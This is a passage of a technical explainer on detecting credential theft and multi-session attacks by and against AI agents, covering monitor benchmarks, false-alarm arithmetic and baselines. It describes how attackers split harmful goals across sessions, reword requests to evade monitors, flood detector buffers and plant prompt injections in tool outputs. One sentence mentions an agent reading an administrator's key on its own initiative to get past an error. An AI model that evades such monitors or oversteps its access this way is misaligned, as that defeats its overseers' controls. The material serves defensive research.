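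The cumulative-sum test can work at this speed if the detector updates it after every read instead of at midnight. For the maintenance agent, the sixth new secret of the day takes S to 4.5. Google has observed an ARTEX sequence with 27 events in 23 seconds, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. If each event were a read of a new secret, the sixth would trigger the alarm after about five seconds. The calculation takes almost no time, but the response will still be too late if the secret store sends its log to the detector every ten minutes or if an analyst takes half an hour to read the alarm.

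Fast campaigns therefore require an automatic response. After an alarm, the secret store could refuse the agent any secret it had never read before but still provide the ones it usually reads. The release agent could then finish its ordinary deployments while an analyst investigated. A legitimate new duty would have to wait, but this is much less disruptive than blocking the agent completely.

Some of the other methods handle fast attacks better than others. A decoy in the secret store can raise an alarm at the first read, whether the attacker takes a minute or a year to reach it. Comparing an agent with similar ones is also quick if the detector has calculated the shares beforehand. A reachability graph that the company rebuilds every night will miss a role that an attacker created at noon, so the detector must at least add new permissions and credentials to the graph as they appear.

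Current attack frameworks are noisy, which makes some of this detection easier. In one ARTEX campaign, the China-aligned group Storm-0940 produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, peaking at 2,900 a minute, and obtained privileged access in under three hours. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that, according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, such tools "trade stealth for speed" and interact with almost everything they find. Both the centre and Google warn that later tools may be quieter.

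A company that replaced its slow tests with fast ones would be vulnerable to those quieter tools. It can instead run several cumulative sums on the same records, for example over minutes, days and weeks, each with its own allowance and limit. Each added test produces more false alarms, so the limits have to rise to keep the total within the alert budget. The slow tests still deserve part of that budget, because an attacker may collect keys for weeks and then use them all within minutes. An alarm during the collection gives the company days to replace the keys.

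## Detecting credential theft spread over many sessions from the text of requests

Counting the credentials an agent reads can raise an alarm only after the reading has begun. The requests sent to the agent arrive earlier, and they usually give a reason for each read. Suppose these three requests, all from Lindqvist's account, led to the release agent's unusual reads:

| Task | Request to the release agent | New credential read |
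|---|---|---|
| run-91 | deploy build 815 and check that the test database accepts connections | test-database password |
| run-117 | deploy build 822 and list the payment settings for the handbook | payment-gateway key |
| run-164 | deploy build 830 and confirm that last night's backup is complete | backup-storage key |

A session is one exchange with an agent, from the first request to the end of the task. Agents often start each session with no memory of the last one, and many filters for harmful requests also keep no memory between sessions. A filter that checked run-117 alone would find a normal deployment and a believable reason to open the payment settings. Comparing all three requests is the only way to see that each deployment now comes with an extra task that needs a new key.

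In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much attackers gain from this gap. They split two harmful projects, a phishing kit and an incendiary device, into small tasks and gave them to nine language models. The average success rate was 18.7% when one prompt contained all the tasks, 26% when the tasks followed one another in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each task had its own session. Two models showed no meaningful rise.

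### The CSTM-Bench scenarios

CSTM-Bench, published in April 2026, is the most detailed test of detectors for this problem. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes its 54 invented scenarios, each with a series of sessions and a short policy for the agent. One policy lets an operations agent manage deployments and respond to incidents, but only within approved procedures.

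| Scenarios | Number | Content |
|---|---|---|
| attack | 26 | a different type of attack in each, spread among ordinary sessions |
| ordinary benign | 14 | legitimate work |
| confusing benign | 14 | legitimate work that resembles an attack when viewed across sessions |

One attack is a credential-harvesting chain spread over 25 sessions with an operations agent, five of which contain part of the attack. The attacker explores the company's systems in two sessions, gains initial access in two and steals the credentials in one. Long passages of ordinary code or documents surround the harmful requests, so even these five sessions are mostly harmless text.

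The 14 confusing scenarios look like attacks but are legitimate. In seven, a long streak of harmless approvals ends with a request for one more, which the policy also allows. In the other seven, two agents each receive half of an instruction and seem to be coordinating in secret.

### Three ways to read the requests

Azarafrooz tested three detectors, each using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and given the agent's policy. The single-session detector reads one session at a time and raises an alarm if any session breaks the policy. The full-log detector puts every message from every session into one model call, in chronological order. The buffer detector also makes one call, but includes only the entries that differ most from what the policy permits, up to a maximum of 50.

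To choose them, the buffer detector needs examples of permitted requests. A language model writes these from the agent's policy, and an embedding model turns each one into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The detector calculates the mean μ of the permitted examples and their covariance Σ, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. A new message x then gets the score

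s(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

If x were a single number, this would be half the square of the z score used earlier. The message's weight is

w(x) = max(0, s(x) − τ),

where the threshold τ comes from the 90th percentile of the permitted examples' distances from the mean. The detector discards messages with zero weight. If more than 50 entries remain, it merges the most similar ones, favouring pairs with a high combined weight, and shows the wording of the heavier entry. The language model receives the remaining messages in their original wording, heaviest first.

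### Results on the original and reworded attacks

Azarafrooz ran the detectors on two sets of scenarios. In the second set, another Claude model reworded the sessions that the single-session detector had flagged to make them look like authorised work. It kept concrete details such as file paths, web addresses and tool names. Within six attempts per session, it got 90 of the 113 flagged sessions past the detector, and the other 23 kept their original wording. The benign scenarios did not change, so each detector raises the same false alarms on both sets.

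| Detector | Attacks found, first set | Attacks found, reworded set | False alarms, ordinary benign | False alarms, confusing benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| single session | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| buffer | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The single-session detector found every attack in the first set, so that set doesn't show a need for memory across sessions. The full-log detector missed three of the attacks, which shows how harmless text can hide an attack. The longest log filled only about 15% of the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, and no message was cut off, so a larger window would not have helped.

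The reworded set is a better test of whether a detector can connect sessions. Azarafrooz lists the attacks that each detector missed, which makes it possible to divide the results further:

| Reworded attacks | Found by full log | Found by buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 14 that the single-session detector still found | 8 | 13 |
| 12 that the single-session detector missed | 5 | 6 |

Most of the buffer's lead therefore comes from attacks that a single session was still enough to reveal. Removing harmless messages seems to have kept them from obscuring an obvious violation. On the 12 attacks that required comparing sessions, the buffer found only one more than the full log and still missed half. Both detectors found the credential-harvesting chain, which was one of these 12, but that is a single scenario.

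The buffer's size probably contributed little to its success. None of the attack scenarios has more than 40 messages, so its 50 places never filled and the detector never had to merge entries. The improvement must have come from discarding ordinary messages, putting the strangest ones first, or using different instructions for the language model. Azarafrooz wrote separate instructions for the buffer detector and acknowledges that their contribution is unknown. A company with thousands of messages a month would depend heavily on the merging rule, which these attacks did not test.

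### How far to trust the numbers

The samples are small. On the reworded set, the buffer found seven attacks that the full log missed, and the full log found one that the buffer missed. If the two detectors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time. Azarafrooz advises treating all the results as directional.

All the scenarios are synthetic, and Claude models did both the detecting and the rewording. Another company's model might judge the reworded sessions differently. Azarafrooz wrote the instructions for the models without systematic tuning, so better instructions could change the ranking. Azarafrooz works at a security company, Intrinsec AI, and tested a commercial version of the buffer, but the paper omits the results. The scenarios are public, so other researchers can test their own detectors on them, but the source code for the experiments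 is not public.

Some of the paper's counts conflict. Azarafrooz writes in two places that the rewording fully disguised 14 attacks, which would leave 12 for the single-session detector to find. But in the results table that detector finds 14 and misses 12, and the appendix names the 12 it missed, so the rewording probably disguised 12. Different passages also give 6, 16 and 19 as the number of attacks with a label on their final, damaging step. Six is too low, because excerpts in the appendix show the label in at least nine.

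The labels matter because the benchmark's main measure should count a detection only if it comes before the attack's final step. Without a label, the measure counts detection at any point. Even with one, the full-log and buffer results don't establish that an alarm would come in time. The full-log detector runs after all the sessions have ended, and the buffer test presents messages by weight instead of time. When either detector flags a scenario, every part of the attack is scored as found. The results therefore show whether a detector could recognise these attacks, but a company would need a separate test to learn whether the detector could stop them.

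The paper's overall score is also misleading as a comparison of these two detectors. On the first set, the full-log detector scores 0.868 and the buffer detector scores 0.775. However, 30% of the score depends on how little the buffer's contents change between checks, since a stable buffer takes less computation to process. The full-log detector gets full marks on this measure even though it has no buffer.

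### Do requests reveal more than logs?

Azarafrooz gives a theoretical reason for reading requests. Let G be the attacker's goal, Q the request, E what the agent does and L the resulting log. If the goal affects each later step only through the one before it, they form a chain:

G → Q → E → L.

The mutual information I(G; Q) measures how much knowing the request reduces uncertainty about the goal. A theorem called the data processing inequality states that later steps in such a chain cannot add information about the first:

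I(G; Q) ≥ I(G; E) ≥ I(G; L).

A request to summarise a configuration file and send the summary to an outside address reveals a plan to take data out of the company, but the log may contain only a file read and a web connection. If the file doesn't exist or the agent refuses, the log contains even less evidence, although the attacker's goal is the same.

The theorem is correct, but the chain does not describe every attack. The release agent in the first example had read a document containing hostile instructions before the prompt flood. The user's request had no connection with the attacker, so I(G; Q) was zero, but the log of repeated attempts to change payment settings revealed a good deal. The thief who used at-101 from another address sent the agent no request. An agent may also read an administrator's key on its own initiative to get past an error during a legitimate task, in which case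 the request cannot reveal a harmful goal because nobody has one.

A detector that reads documents and tool results as well as the user's requests can see the hostile instructions, but it still has to determine whether the agent followed them. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested this in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, using conversations in which a tool's output contained a hostile instruction. The agent obeyed the instruction in the harmful conversations, and in the benign ones it refused and finished the user's task.

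They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful conversation higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5. A detector that read the whole conversation, including the tool's output, scored 0.52 when it judged the intent of the tasks and 0.985 when it judged the agent's current action. The hostile text appears in both kinds of conversation, so only the agent's response distinguishes them. An alert on the text alone would warn the company of an attempted attack, but it would also use up the alert budget on attempts the agent ignored.

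On attacks in which the user divided a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, the detector that judged actions scored almost as well as the one that judged intent (0.952 versus 0.960). One language model wrote all the conversations. Each attack took place within a single conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how either method would perform across sessions.

A detector may also fail to extract all the information in a text. The full log contains every message in the buffer, so by the same theorem it holds at least as much information about the attacker's goal, but the full-log detector found 13 reworded attacks and the buffer detector found 19. The inequality is a good reason to collect requests, but it doesn't reliably show which detector will find more attacks.

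### Tracking what the agent produced

Attackers can also lie in their requests, as GTG-1002's operators did when they claimed to work for security companies. In some CSTM-Bench attacks, the attacker ends by claiming that the earlier sessions were an authorised drill and asking for the alert to be withdrawn. The benchmark scores a withdrawal as a missed attack because the detector can't check the claim. Such claims don't affect a count of the credentials that were read.

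Isak and Dressman respond by judging only what the agent produced. Experts list the components of each kind of attack. A language model then checks the agent's output in each session against this list, and the detector adds any new components to a permanent inventory for the user. The detector raises an alarm when the inventory contains a set share of one attack's components. For credential harvesting, a company could list components such as a payment key, a backup key and a connection to an outside server.

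In a test with 336 scenarios, the inventory detected 75.0% of attacks, a buffer of the 20 most suspicious messages detected 72.0%, and a detector that judged each session alone detected 44.6%. About 95% of each method's alarms were real attacks. Keeping information from earlier sessions clearly improved detection, but the difference between the inventory and the buffer is small. The benign material came from public chatbot conversations and failed attacks, so the test included few engineers whose normal work involves credentials.

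Isak and Dressman also flooded the detectors with copies of one session's messages. The buffer's recall fell from 59% to 43% with 25 copies, while the inventory's fell from 73% to 66%. With 15 copies, however, the buffer's recall was 71%. They present their buffer as a version of Azarafrooz's approach, but theirs selects messages that resemble known attacks, and copies can fill it. Azarafrooz's buffer would merge identical messages first, so this kind of flooding would probably harm it less.

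Unlike the cumulative sum, a permanent inventory never shrinks during quiet periods, so it can raise false alarms. An engineer who handles payments in January, backups in April and outside connections in September would eventually collect all three components without doing anything wrong. If the company deletes components after three months, it avoids this false alarm but will miss an attacker who works that slowly.

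### Attacks spread over several accounts

A per-user inventory also fails when an attacker divides the work among several users' accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector that groups similar requests from different accounts as they arrive. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. If a request is suspicious enough, or its group has accumulated enough evidence, a language model reviews the most suspicious related requests together. This review affects few requests, so about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay.

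The test mixed cybersecurity attacks in with ordinary coding and web conversations. With ten benign conversations for every harmful one, the new detector found 81 to 87% of the attacks and wrongly refused 2.4 to 3.1% of the benign conversations. The ordinary monitor found 75% of the attacks and wrongly refused 2.7% of the benign conversations. With 100 benign conversations for every harmful one, the new detector found 65.8% of the attacks and the ordinary monitor found 55%, and each wrongly refused 1.47% of the benign conversations.

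That is a real improvement, but the error rate is still high for a busy service. At 1.47%, the 27,200 benign conversations that Brown and colleagues use as an example of their traffic would produce about 400 false refusals. If a company had this much traffic in a day and an analyst had to check each refusal, the number of checks would far exceed the ten-alert budget that Canale assumed.

Grouping also depends on the attacker's requests having something in common. During two months of testing by people who knew how the detector worked, changing vocabulary and file names sometimes split an attack between groups. Brown and colleagues responded by comparing each request with several nearby groups, though they acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) similarly found that attacks divided into smaller questions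 often still got past an earlier detector that tracked requests across conversations.

### Privacy and retention

A company must keep much more sensitive material to read requests than to count credentials. Azarafrooz's buffer has 50 slots, each holding up to five messages in their original wording. Engineers often paste configuration files into requests, so a detector could end up storing any credentials those files contain.

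The company can reduce this risk by replacing each secret with a keyed hash before storing the message. The same secret always produces the same hash, so the detector can still match it across sessions. A thief without the key can't test guesses against the hash. File paths, web addresses and tool names should stay readable where possible, because the detector can use them to connect sessions even after an attacker changes the surrounding words.

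The retention period limits which attacks the detector can find. Nine days passed between the first and last reads in the harvesting extract. If the company deleted requests after seven days, the request for the test-database password would be gone before the request involving the backup key arrived. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) recommends that agents forget highly sensitive context after a few turns, but notes that defenders need a long memory to recognise slow attacks. A company can do both by deleting the context from the agent's memory and keeping a separate, restricted record for the detector.

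It can also keep some details longer than others. For example, it could delete the wording after 14 days but keep the date, the agent, the person and the names of the requested resources for 90 days. The detector could still flag slow credential collection on day 60, but the analyst could no longer read the reasons given for the early requests, so some legitimate work would take longer to clear.

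Monitoring also intrudes on employees' privacy. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". In their tests, most of the models that judged actions flagged 28 to 48% of conversations in which the agent had refused a harmful request as soon as it was due to act. Detectors that compare accounts expose more people, because an alarm about Lindqvist may also show an analyst his colleagues' requests. The company can limit this by first showing the analyst only resource names and requiring a recorded reason before revealing anyone's full messages.

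## Why legitimate bursts of activity raise false alarms

Most alarms about Lindqvist or the release agent will concern legitimate work, because attacks are rare and busy nights are common. Suppose the company moves its web shop to another data centre one Saturday. Nobody attacks it, but the move could set off detectors for all three patterns:

| Time | What the release agent does | Likely alarm |
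|---|---|---|
| 22:00–23:00 | asks Moreno to approve 18 changes, two of which she first refuses because a test is missing | many prompts to one reviewer, repeats after a refusal |
| 22:40–23:30 | runs workers in both data centres with the same access token | one token at several addresses |
| 23:10–23:20 | reads 45 secrets, most of them for the first time, to copy them to a new secret store | many first-time reads |

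An analyst who knows about the move can dismiss these alarms in a minute, but a detector can do so only if it has access to the company's plans.

### Look-alikes of each pattern

An unplanned outage resembles a prompt flood even more closely. The agent tries one repair after another, each repair needs approval, and Moreno answers within seconds because she has been working on the fault for an hour. In Canale's simulation, one such incident leaves 20 to 70 events in six logs.

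Agents also repeat requests because their tools fail. In tests reported in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), about 17 to 28% of shell command calls failed for three model configurations, and 95.4% of a fourth configuration's 2,757 attempts to edit files failed. An agent that needed approval for every attempt would flood its reviewer with requests even if no attacker were involved.

Legitimate activity can look like token replay when one token is used from several network addresses. When demand rises, a company starts extra workers, which may share a token but have different addresses. A system may retry a failed request through a different gateway. A laptop may switch from the office network to a phone connection in the middle of a task. Parallel refreshes of one token, as with the two workers on Lindqvist's laptop, cause a separate kind of false alarm.

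Migrations and scheduled key changes look the most like credential harvesting, because one program reads or replaces nearly every secret the company has. If the company changes its keys every quarter, a 60-day baseline may contain no key change, so each one looks unprecedented.

Legitimate activity sometimes leaves the same records as the activity a detector is meant to find. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which tests ways to find unauthorised agents on company computers, pairs an agent with an ordinary program that runs the same script, with the same shell and the same pattern of connections. A rule based only on behaviour must flag both or neither. The detector can separate them only by checking which remote service each one contacts. For the Saturday move, it would need to check whether anyone authorised the move, which more detail about the 45 reads would not show.

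### The arithmetic of rare attacks

False alarms outnumber real ones even when a detector seldom makes a mistake. Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day, of which 2 are malicious. The detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it flags 1% of the harmless sessions. The share of its alerts that are real is

(0.95 × 2) / (0.95 × 2 + 0.01 × 9,998) = 1.9 / 101.9 ≈ 1.9%.

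Each day the analysts receive about 100 false alerts and 1.9 true ones. Perfect recall would raise the real share only to 2.0%. A lower false-positive rate makes far more difference:

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 66% |

Judging a detector by its 95% recall while ignoring how rare attacks are is an example of the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) applied this idea to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two daily intrusions, each affecting ten records. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that found every intrusion could flag only about one harmless record in 100,000.

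That limit is stricter than the 0.01% in the table because Axelsson's rate is per record and the table's is per session. A false-positive rate therefore means little without its unit. At this company, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per session produces ten false alerts a day, but the same rate per log record could produce thousands. Two decades after Axelsson's paper, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that researchers still had no clear idea what counts as a low false-alarm rate.

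Axelsson expected a security officer who received 100 false alarms a day to stop responding to them. This is the analyst's version of approval fatigue, and attackers can exploit it too. Axelsson notes that the best time for burglars to defeat an alarm system is during the day, when the guards are used to false alarms.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from one security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were true attacks, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 49% were look-alikes, in which the rule matched correctly but the activity had a business reason.

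### Recall within an alert budget

A detector's total recall can be misleading because analysts can read only so many alerts. Recall within an alert budget is the share of attacks that a detector finds before its false positives exceed the number the team can review. To calculate it, one goes through the alerts from highest to lowest score and stops when the budget runs out.

Suppose four attacks occur in a day and the budget is three false positives. The detector misses one attack and raises seven alerts, which from highest score to lowest are real, false, real, false, false, false and real. Its total recall is 3 out of 4, or 75%. But the last real alert comes after the fourth false one, so nobody reads it, and recall within the budget is 2 out of 4, or 50%.

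The fixed rules in Canale's simulation, 29 signatures that each match a single event, found 73% of all attacks at 4,640 false positives a day, but only 1% when limited to 100 false positives a day. Signatures rank alerts poorly because they don't distinguish harmless matches from malicious ones, so they give no basis for putting the real attacks first.

The measure is somewhat generous because it uses the correct answers to decide where to stop, while a real team must set its threshold in advance. When Canale set thresholds in advance for some of the better detectors, those detectors averaged about ten false positives a day but exceeded ten in two to four of the seven test runs. The simulation contains about 35 attacks a day among 200 people, far more than a real company of that size would face. With fewer attacks, a larger share of each day's alerts would be false.

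Growth makes the problem worse. With ten times the people and traffic, false positives rose from about 4,600 to 65,000 a day for the signatures and from 318 to 2,700 a day for the behaviour baselines. A company that adds agents faster than analysts should expect the same trend.

### Why averages mislead

Part of the excess comes from wrongly assuming that requests arrive independently of one another. If an agent averages four approval requests an hour, a Poisson model, which makes this assumption, puts 12 or more requests in only 0.09% of hours. A company with 100 such agents (2,400 agent-hours a day) would therefore expect an alert set at 12 requests an hour to produce about two false alarms a day.

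In a Poisson model the variance of the hourly count equals its mean, here 4. Real requests come in clusters, because one deployment needs ten approvals and then nothing happens until the next one. Suppose the company measures a variance of 20. The negative binomial distribution, which allows for this extra spread, has variance

σ² = μ + μ² / r,

where a smaller r means stronger clustering. With μ = 4 and σ² = 20, r is 1. In that case the chance of k or more requests in an hour has a simple form:

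P(X ≥ k) = (μ / (1 + μ))ᵏ = 0.8¹² ≈ 6.9%.

The same threshold now produces about 165 false alarms a day instead of 2, although the average is unchanged. The company would have to raise the threshold to 32 requests an hour to get back to about 2 false alarms a day. An attacker could then send Moreno 31 prompts in an hour without triggering the alert.

Before setting a threshold, a company can check for this by dividing the variance of its hourly counts by their mean. A result near 1 fits the Poisson model, and here the result is 5. The same check applies to the cumulative-sum test for new secrets, because its estimate of one false alarm in 180 days was based on Poisson counts. Even the better model treats each hour as independent, but a release night makes many agents busy at once, so some days would bring far more than 165 alarms and others far fewer.

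Measurements show that requests to language models are strongly clustered in time. *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026) notes that real requests depart substantially from the Poisson model. *FineServe* (2026) found that bursts occurred regularly rather than only on a few abnormal days. Agents add to the bursts because they don't pause to think between steps as people do. According to *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026), the typical gap between an agent's requests is close to zero, compared with 2 to 5 seconds for people.

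*Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two weeks of agent traffic on a large commercial platform, covering 11.7 million requests in 948,400 sessions. The median session made two requests to the model, but 1% made 250 or more, and the busiest 5% of sessions accounted for 56.1% of all requests. A rule that flagged every session in that top 1% would raise about 680 alerts a day. The exact figures won't apply to approval prompts or reads of secrets, because they count requests to a model. But tool calls and approvals follow from those requests, and they are likely to be uneven as well.

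### Baselines by hour and by group

A detector can account for bursts that happen on a schedule by keeping a separate baseline for each hour of the day. Suppose an agent averages eight approval requests an hour for 12 hours and makes none for the other 12. Over the whole day, its hourly count has a mean of 4 and a variance of 20, as before. For 100 such agents, a single threshold has to be about 18 to keep false alarms to two a day, so an attacker could send 17 prompts in an idle hour without being flagged. An hourly baseline would flag even a few prompts in that hour, but it wouldn't allow a much lower threshold during working hours, when the agent is busy.

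Canale tested hourly baselines on data thefts, including 14 replication spikes, in which an attacker copies data between sites at several times the usual rate. Nightly backups also copy data between sites, at about 30 times the daytime level, between 01:00 and 04:30. Baselines that ignored the hour missed 12 of the 14 spikes and raised ten false alarms, all caused by backups. The backups had made the normal range so wide that most of the thefts fell inside it. With hourly baselines, the same system found seven of the 14 spikes and raised no false alarms about the volume of data copied between sites. The hourly baselines were written after the other detectors' misses were known, so they may do less well against thefts they weren't designed to catch.

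An attacker who knows the schedule can steal data during the nightly backup. If the company normally copies 10 GB an hour by day and 300 GB an hour at night, an extra 30 GB in an hour quadruples daytime traffic but adds only 10% to nighttime traffic. A separate baseline for each hour of the week also needs more history, because sixty days of records give about 1,440 hourly counts but only eight or nine for any one hour of the week, such as Saturday at 22:00.

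Some agents also run outside working hours. On the platform Zheng and colleagues studied, requests on weekday nights fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, but tasks that the agents started automatically were spread much more evenly over the day. Most recurring automated tasks ran at least every half hour, so the usual interval between runs is a better baseline for them than the time of day. A detector that accounts for neither will mistake regular work for an attack, as simple baseline detectors did in a small experiment on synthetic network traffic in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026).

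For unscheduled bursts, the company can compare an agent's approval requests with those of similar agents, as it can with new secrets. If a release agent sends 20 requests in an hour when the median release agent sends 18, the whole group is probably busy with the same release. The comparison doesn't help with an outage that affects only the web shop, or with a key change assigned to a single agent. Attackers can also exploit it by timing a prompt flood for a release night, when the flood is hard to distinguish from the rest of the group's prompts.

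### Tickets, incidents and declared tasks

Many companies record planned work in change tickets and unplanned faults in incident records. A detector that can read these records could match the Saturday move to its ticket and lower the priority of all three alarms. This kind of context helped modestly in Canale's simulation. When the rules could not check who was on call for emergencies, their false positives rose from 67 to 76 a day, with little change in recall.

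The source of the link matters more than its presence. Suppose the release agent asks for access to the payment-gateway key and writes "needed for CHG-4471" in the justification. Anyone who can send the request can write that text. The number may be invented, or the agent may have copied it from a genuine ticket for other work, perhaps because a hostile document told it to. Canale gave a simulated attacker several attempts to write cover stories into fields the attacker controlled. The texts that led a language model to dismiss an alert included a ticket number in a justification.

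The detector should therefore ignore the justification and look up the ticket itself. It can check the following details against the change system:

| Detail | What the Saturday ticket should show |
|---|---|
| author and approver | two people, neither of them acting through the agent |
| time of approval | before the first read |
| agent | release |
| period | Saturday 22:00 to Sunday 02:00 |
| resources | the 45 named web-shop secrets |

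If the agent reads a 46th secret, or reads one of the 45 on Monday, the ticket doesn't cover it and the alert stands. This works only if tickets are specific, because one that says "data-centre move, all systems" would justify dismissing almost any alert for four hours. Outages are harder still, because engineers often open the incident record after repairs have begun, and an attacker may cause an outage to get a genuine incident number. Someone must also approve the tickets, and if Moreno approves 40 a day, she is as prone to fatigue with them as with her other prompts.

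A declared task scope is the company's record, made before the agent starts, of which systems and secrets a task should need. The detector flags anything else. The company should base the scope on Lindqvist's request and a list for that type of task, and fix it before the agent reads any outside text. If the agent can write or widen its own scope, instructions in a hostile document can lead it to include the payment-gateway key. But a fixed scope works less well for open-ended requests such as the backup investigation, because each additional system or secret the agent needs triggers either a false alarm or another approval prompt.

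Text-based detectors also raise false alarms about work that a company's policy allows, as the buffer detector did in CSTM-Bench.

### Suppression lists

The quickest response to a repeated false alarm is to exclude its cause from the rule. After the third alert about the nightly backup, for example, an analyst adds the backup program to a suppression list. This works very well in the short term. One set of Canale's rules, which combined events over time, raised 4,310 false positives a day. Similar rules with exceptions for the identities that had triggered them during normal work raised 62 a day, while recall fell only from 69% to 60%.

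But those figures also include attacks that the rules were not designed for. Recall was 85% on the attack types that Canale had used to tune the rules and exceptions, and 22% on types written afterwards. The exceptions were probably not the only cause of the drop, since some new attacks may have matched no rule. Still, a team that tests its exceptions only against familiar attacks will overestimate how safe those exceptions are.

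Exceptions also tend to stay. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules, and counted 1,642 additions of exceptions and 304 withdrawals. They estimate that 86.7% of exceptions are still in force after three years. Exceptions lasted just as long when the rule was the collection's only one for an attack technique, so maintainers don't seem to have reviewed the riskiest exceptions first. Exceptions stay because analysts add them to stop a nuisance, but nobody has the job of checking later whether they are still needed. Companies may manage their private lists better or worse than this public project.

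Attackers can exploit some exceptions just by choosing the right filename. An ordinary program without special privileges could meet 64.1% of the exceptions based on a file's name or location. An exception for any agent task named "rotate-keys" has the same flaw. The company should tie the exception to the authenticated identity of its key-changing agent, the secrets that agent manages and the hours when it runs. The exception should also have an expiry date, although the false alarms will return then if nobody has fixed their cause.

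### New agents

All these methods work best for an agent with a long history. In Canale's simulation the detectors learned for 12 hours before scoring began, which is longer than many agents exist. A new release agent can borrow the average of its group and rely more on its own records as they build up:

estimate = (n × own average + m × group average) / (n + m).

Here n is the number of days of history and m sets the weight of the group's average. Suppose the group averages three secrets a day, a new agent reads nine a day, and m = 10. After three days, the estimate is (27 + 30) / 13 ≈ 4.4, so nine still looks high. After 60 days, it is (540 + 30) / 70 ≈ 8.1, so nine looks normal.

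A larger m protects the company for longer if an attacker controlled the agent from the start, but it also prolongs the false alarms about a new agent whose job requires nine secrets. A company can reduce both problems by giving new agents few permissions and adding more as their duties become clear, though each addition takes someone's time.

Alerting on novelty stops working when new things appear constantly. Canale added a stream of harmless new programs to the simulated company's computers. With 300 arriving a day, a detector that gave less weight to frequent signals found 5% of attacks that used a new malicious program, compared with 70% when there were no harmless ones. If a company starts hundreds of new agents a day, an alert for "first activity by an unknown agent" will be just as uninformative.

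### Changes of model and changes of job

An agent's behavior can change overnight when the company replaces its language model. *AOS-Bench* (2026) gave different models the same changing lists of tasks and recorded their tool calls. On one workload of 30 tasks, Opus 5 requested its next task 69 times and passed work to sub-agents 20 times. A DeepSeek model requested its next task three times, never used a sub-agent, and made 84% of its calls to the shell. Compared with a baseline built on either model, the other would look like a different agent, even though both were doing their assigned work. Two versions of a model from the same developer may differ less, but the security team can't know until it has compared them.

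The team can run the new version on a fixed set of ordinary tasks before release and build a provisional baseline from the results. The set will miss unusual work, so some false alarms will remain. Logs should also record the model version with each action. If all copies of the release agent change their behaviour when they are updated, the update is the likely cause, whereas a change in one copy needs another explanation. The test isn't conclusive, because tampering with the update or the agents' shared instructions will also change all copies at once.

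Ordinary changes at a company have a milder effect. When Canale added a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday to the simulation, the baselines' false positives rose by about a quarter, from 317 to 393 a day. A common response is to raise alert thresholds for a week or two after a known change. This keeps the number of alerts manageable, but an attacker is less likely to be detected during that period, and product launch dates are often public.

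### Baselines that already contain an attack

A baseline records what usually happens, whether or not it is legitimate. The release agent from the first example read an average of three secrets a day with a standard deviation of 1, so a day with nine scored 6. Suppose instead that an attacker was already taking six extra secrets on 20 of the 60 days that the company used to build its baseline. The mean rises to

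3 + 6 × 20/60 = 5,

and the variance to

1 + 6² × (1/3) × (2/3) = 9,

so the standard deviation is 3. A day with nine secrets now scores (9 − 5) / 3 ≈ 1.3. The agent would have to read more than 17 secrets in a day to pass the threshold of 4.

The median would be less distorted, rising only from 3 to about 4, because two-thirds of the days were normal. But it fails once the attacker has been active on more than half the days, as with a stolen key that has been in use for months. Exceptions are vulnerable too, since a team that suppresses every alert that fired during a learning period may suppress those caused by the attack. Canale's scoring excludes attacks that began before the learning period ended, so the published recall doesn't measure how often the detectors miss these attacks.

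To find an attack of this kind, the company has to compare the baseline with something the attacker didn't influence. It can use other agents with the same job, or records from before the agent had access to anything valuable. Someone who knows the job can also check why each secret is in the baseline. This takes a few minutes for an agent that uses 15 secrets, but if a general assistant has touched 400 systems, the reviewer may end up approving the list without checking it carefully, as Moreno does with her fiftieth prompt.

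## Combining weak signals and deciding which alerts to read

Most detectors for a single pattern raise too many false alarms if they are sensitive enough to find a careful attacker. A company can treat these alarms as weak signals and alert an analyst only when several concern the same agent. Security teams call this risk-based alerting.

### From separate signals to one risk score

Suppose an attacker takes control of the release agent. The agent floods Moreno with approval prompts, its token appears on a new network, and it reads secrets that it doesn't normally use. Three detectors raise alerts, but each reports a different name. The prompt detector counts prompts per reviewer, so it reports Moreno. The token detector reports the token, at-101, and the secrets detector reports the agent, "release". Before the company can combine the signals, it has to look up which agent sent the prompts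 and which agent the authorization server issued at-101 to.

Canale's simulated company has similar lookup tables for devices, services and software builds. Without the table that links devices to their owners, the system treated a person's laptop and account as separate identities, each with half the evidence. Both raised alerts, so false positives rose from 31 to 51 a day, while recall hardly changed.

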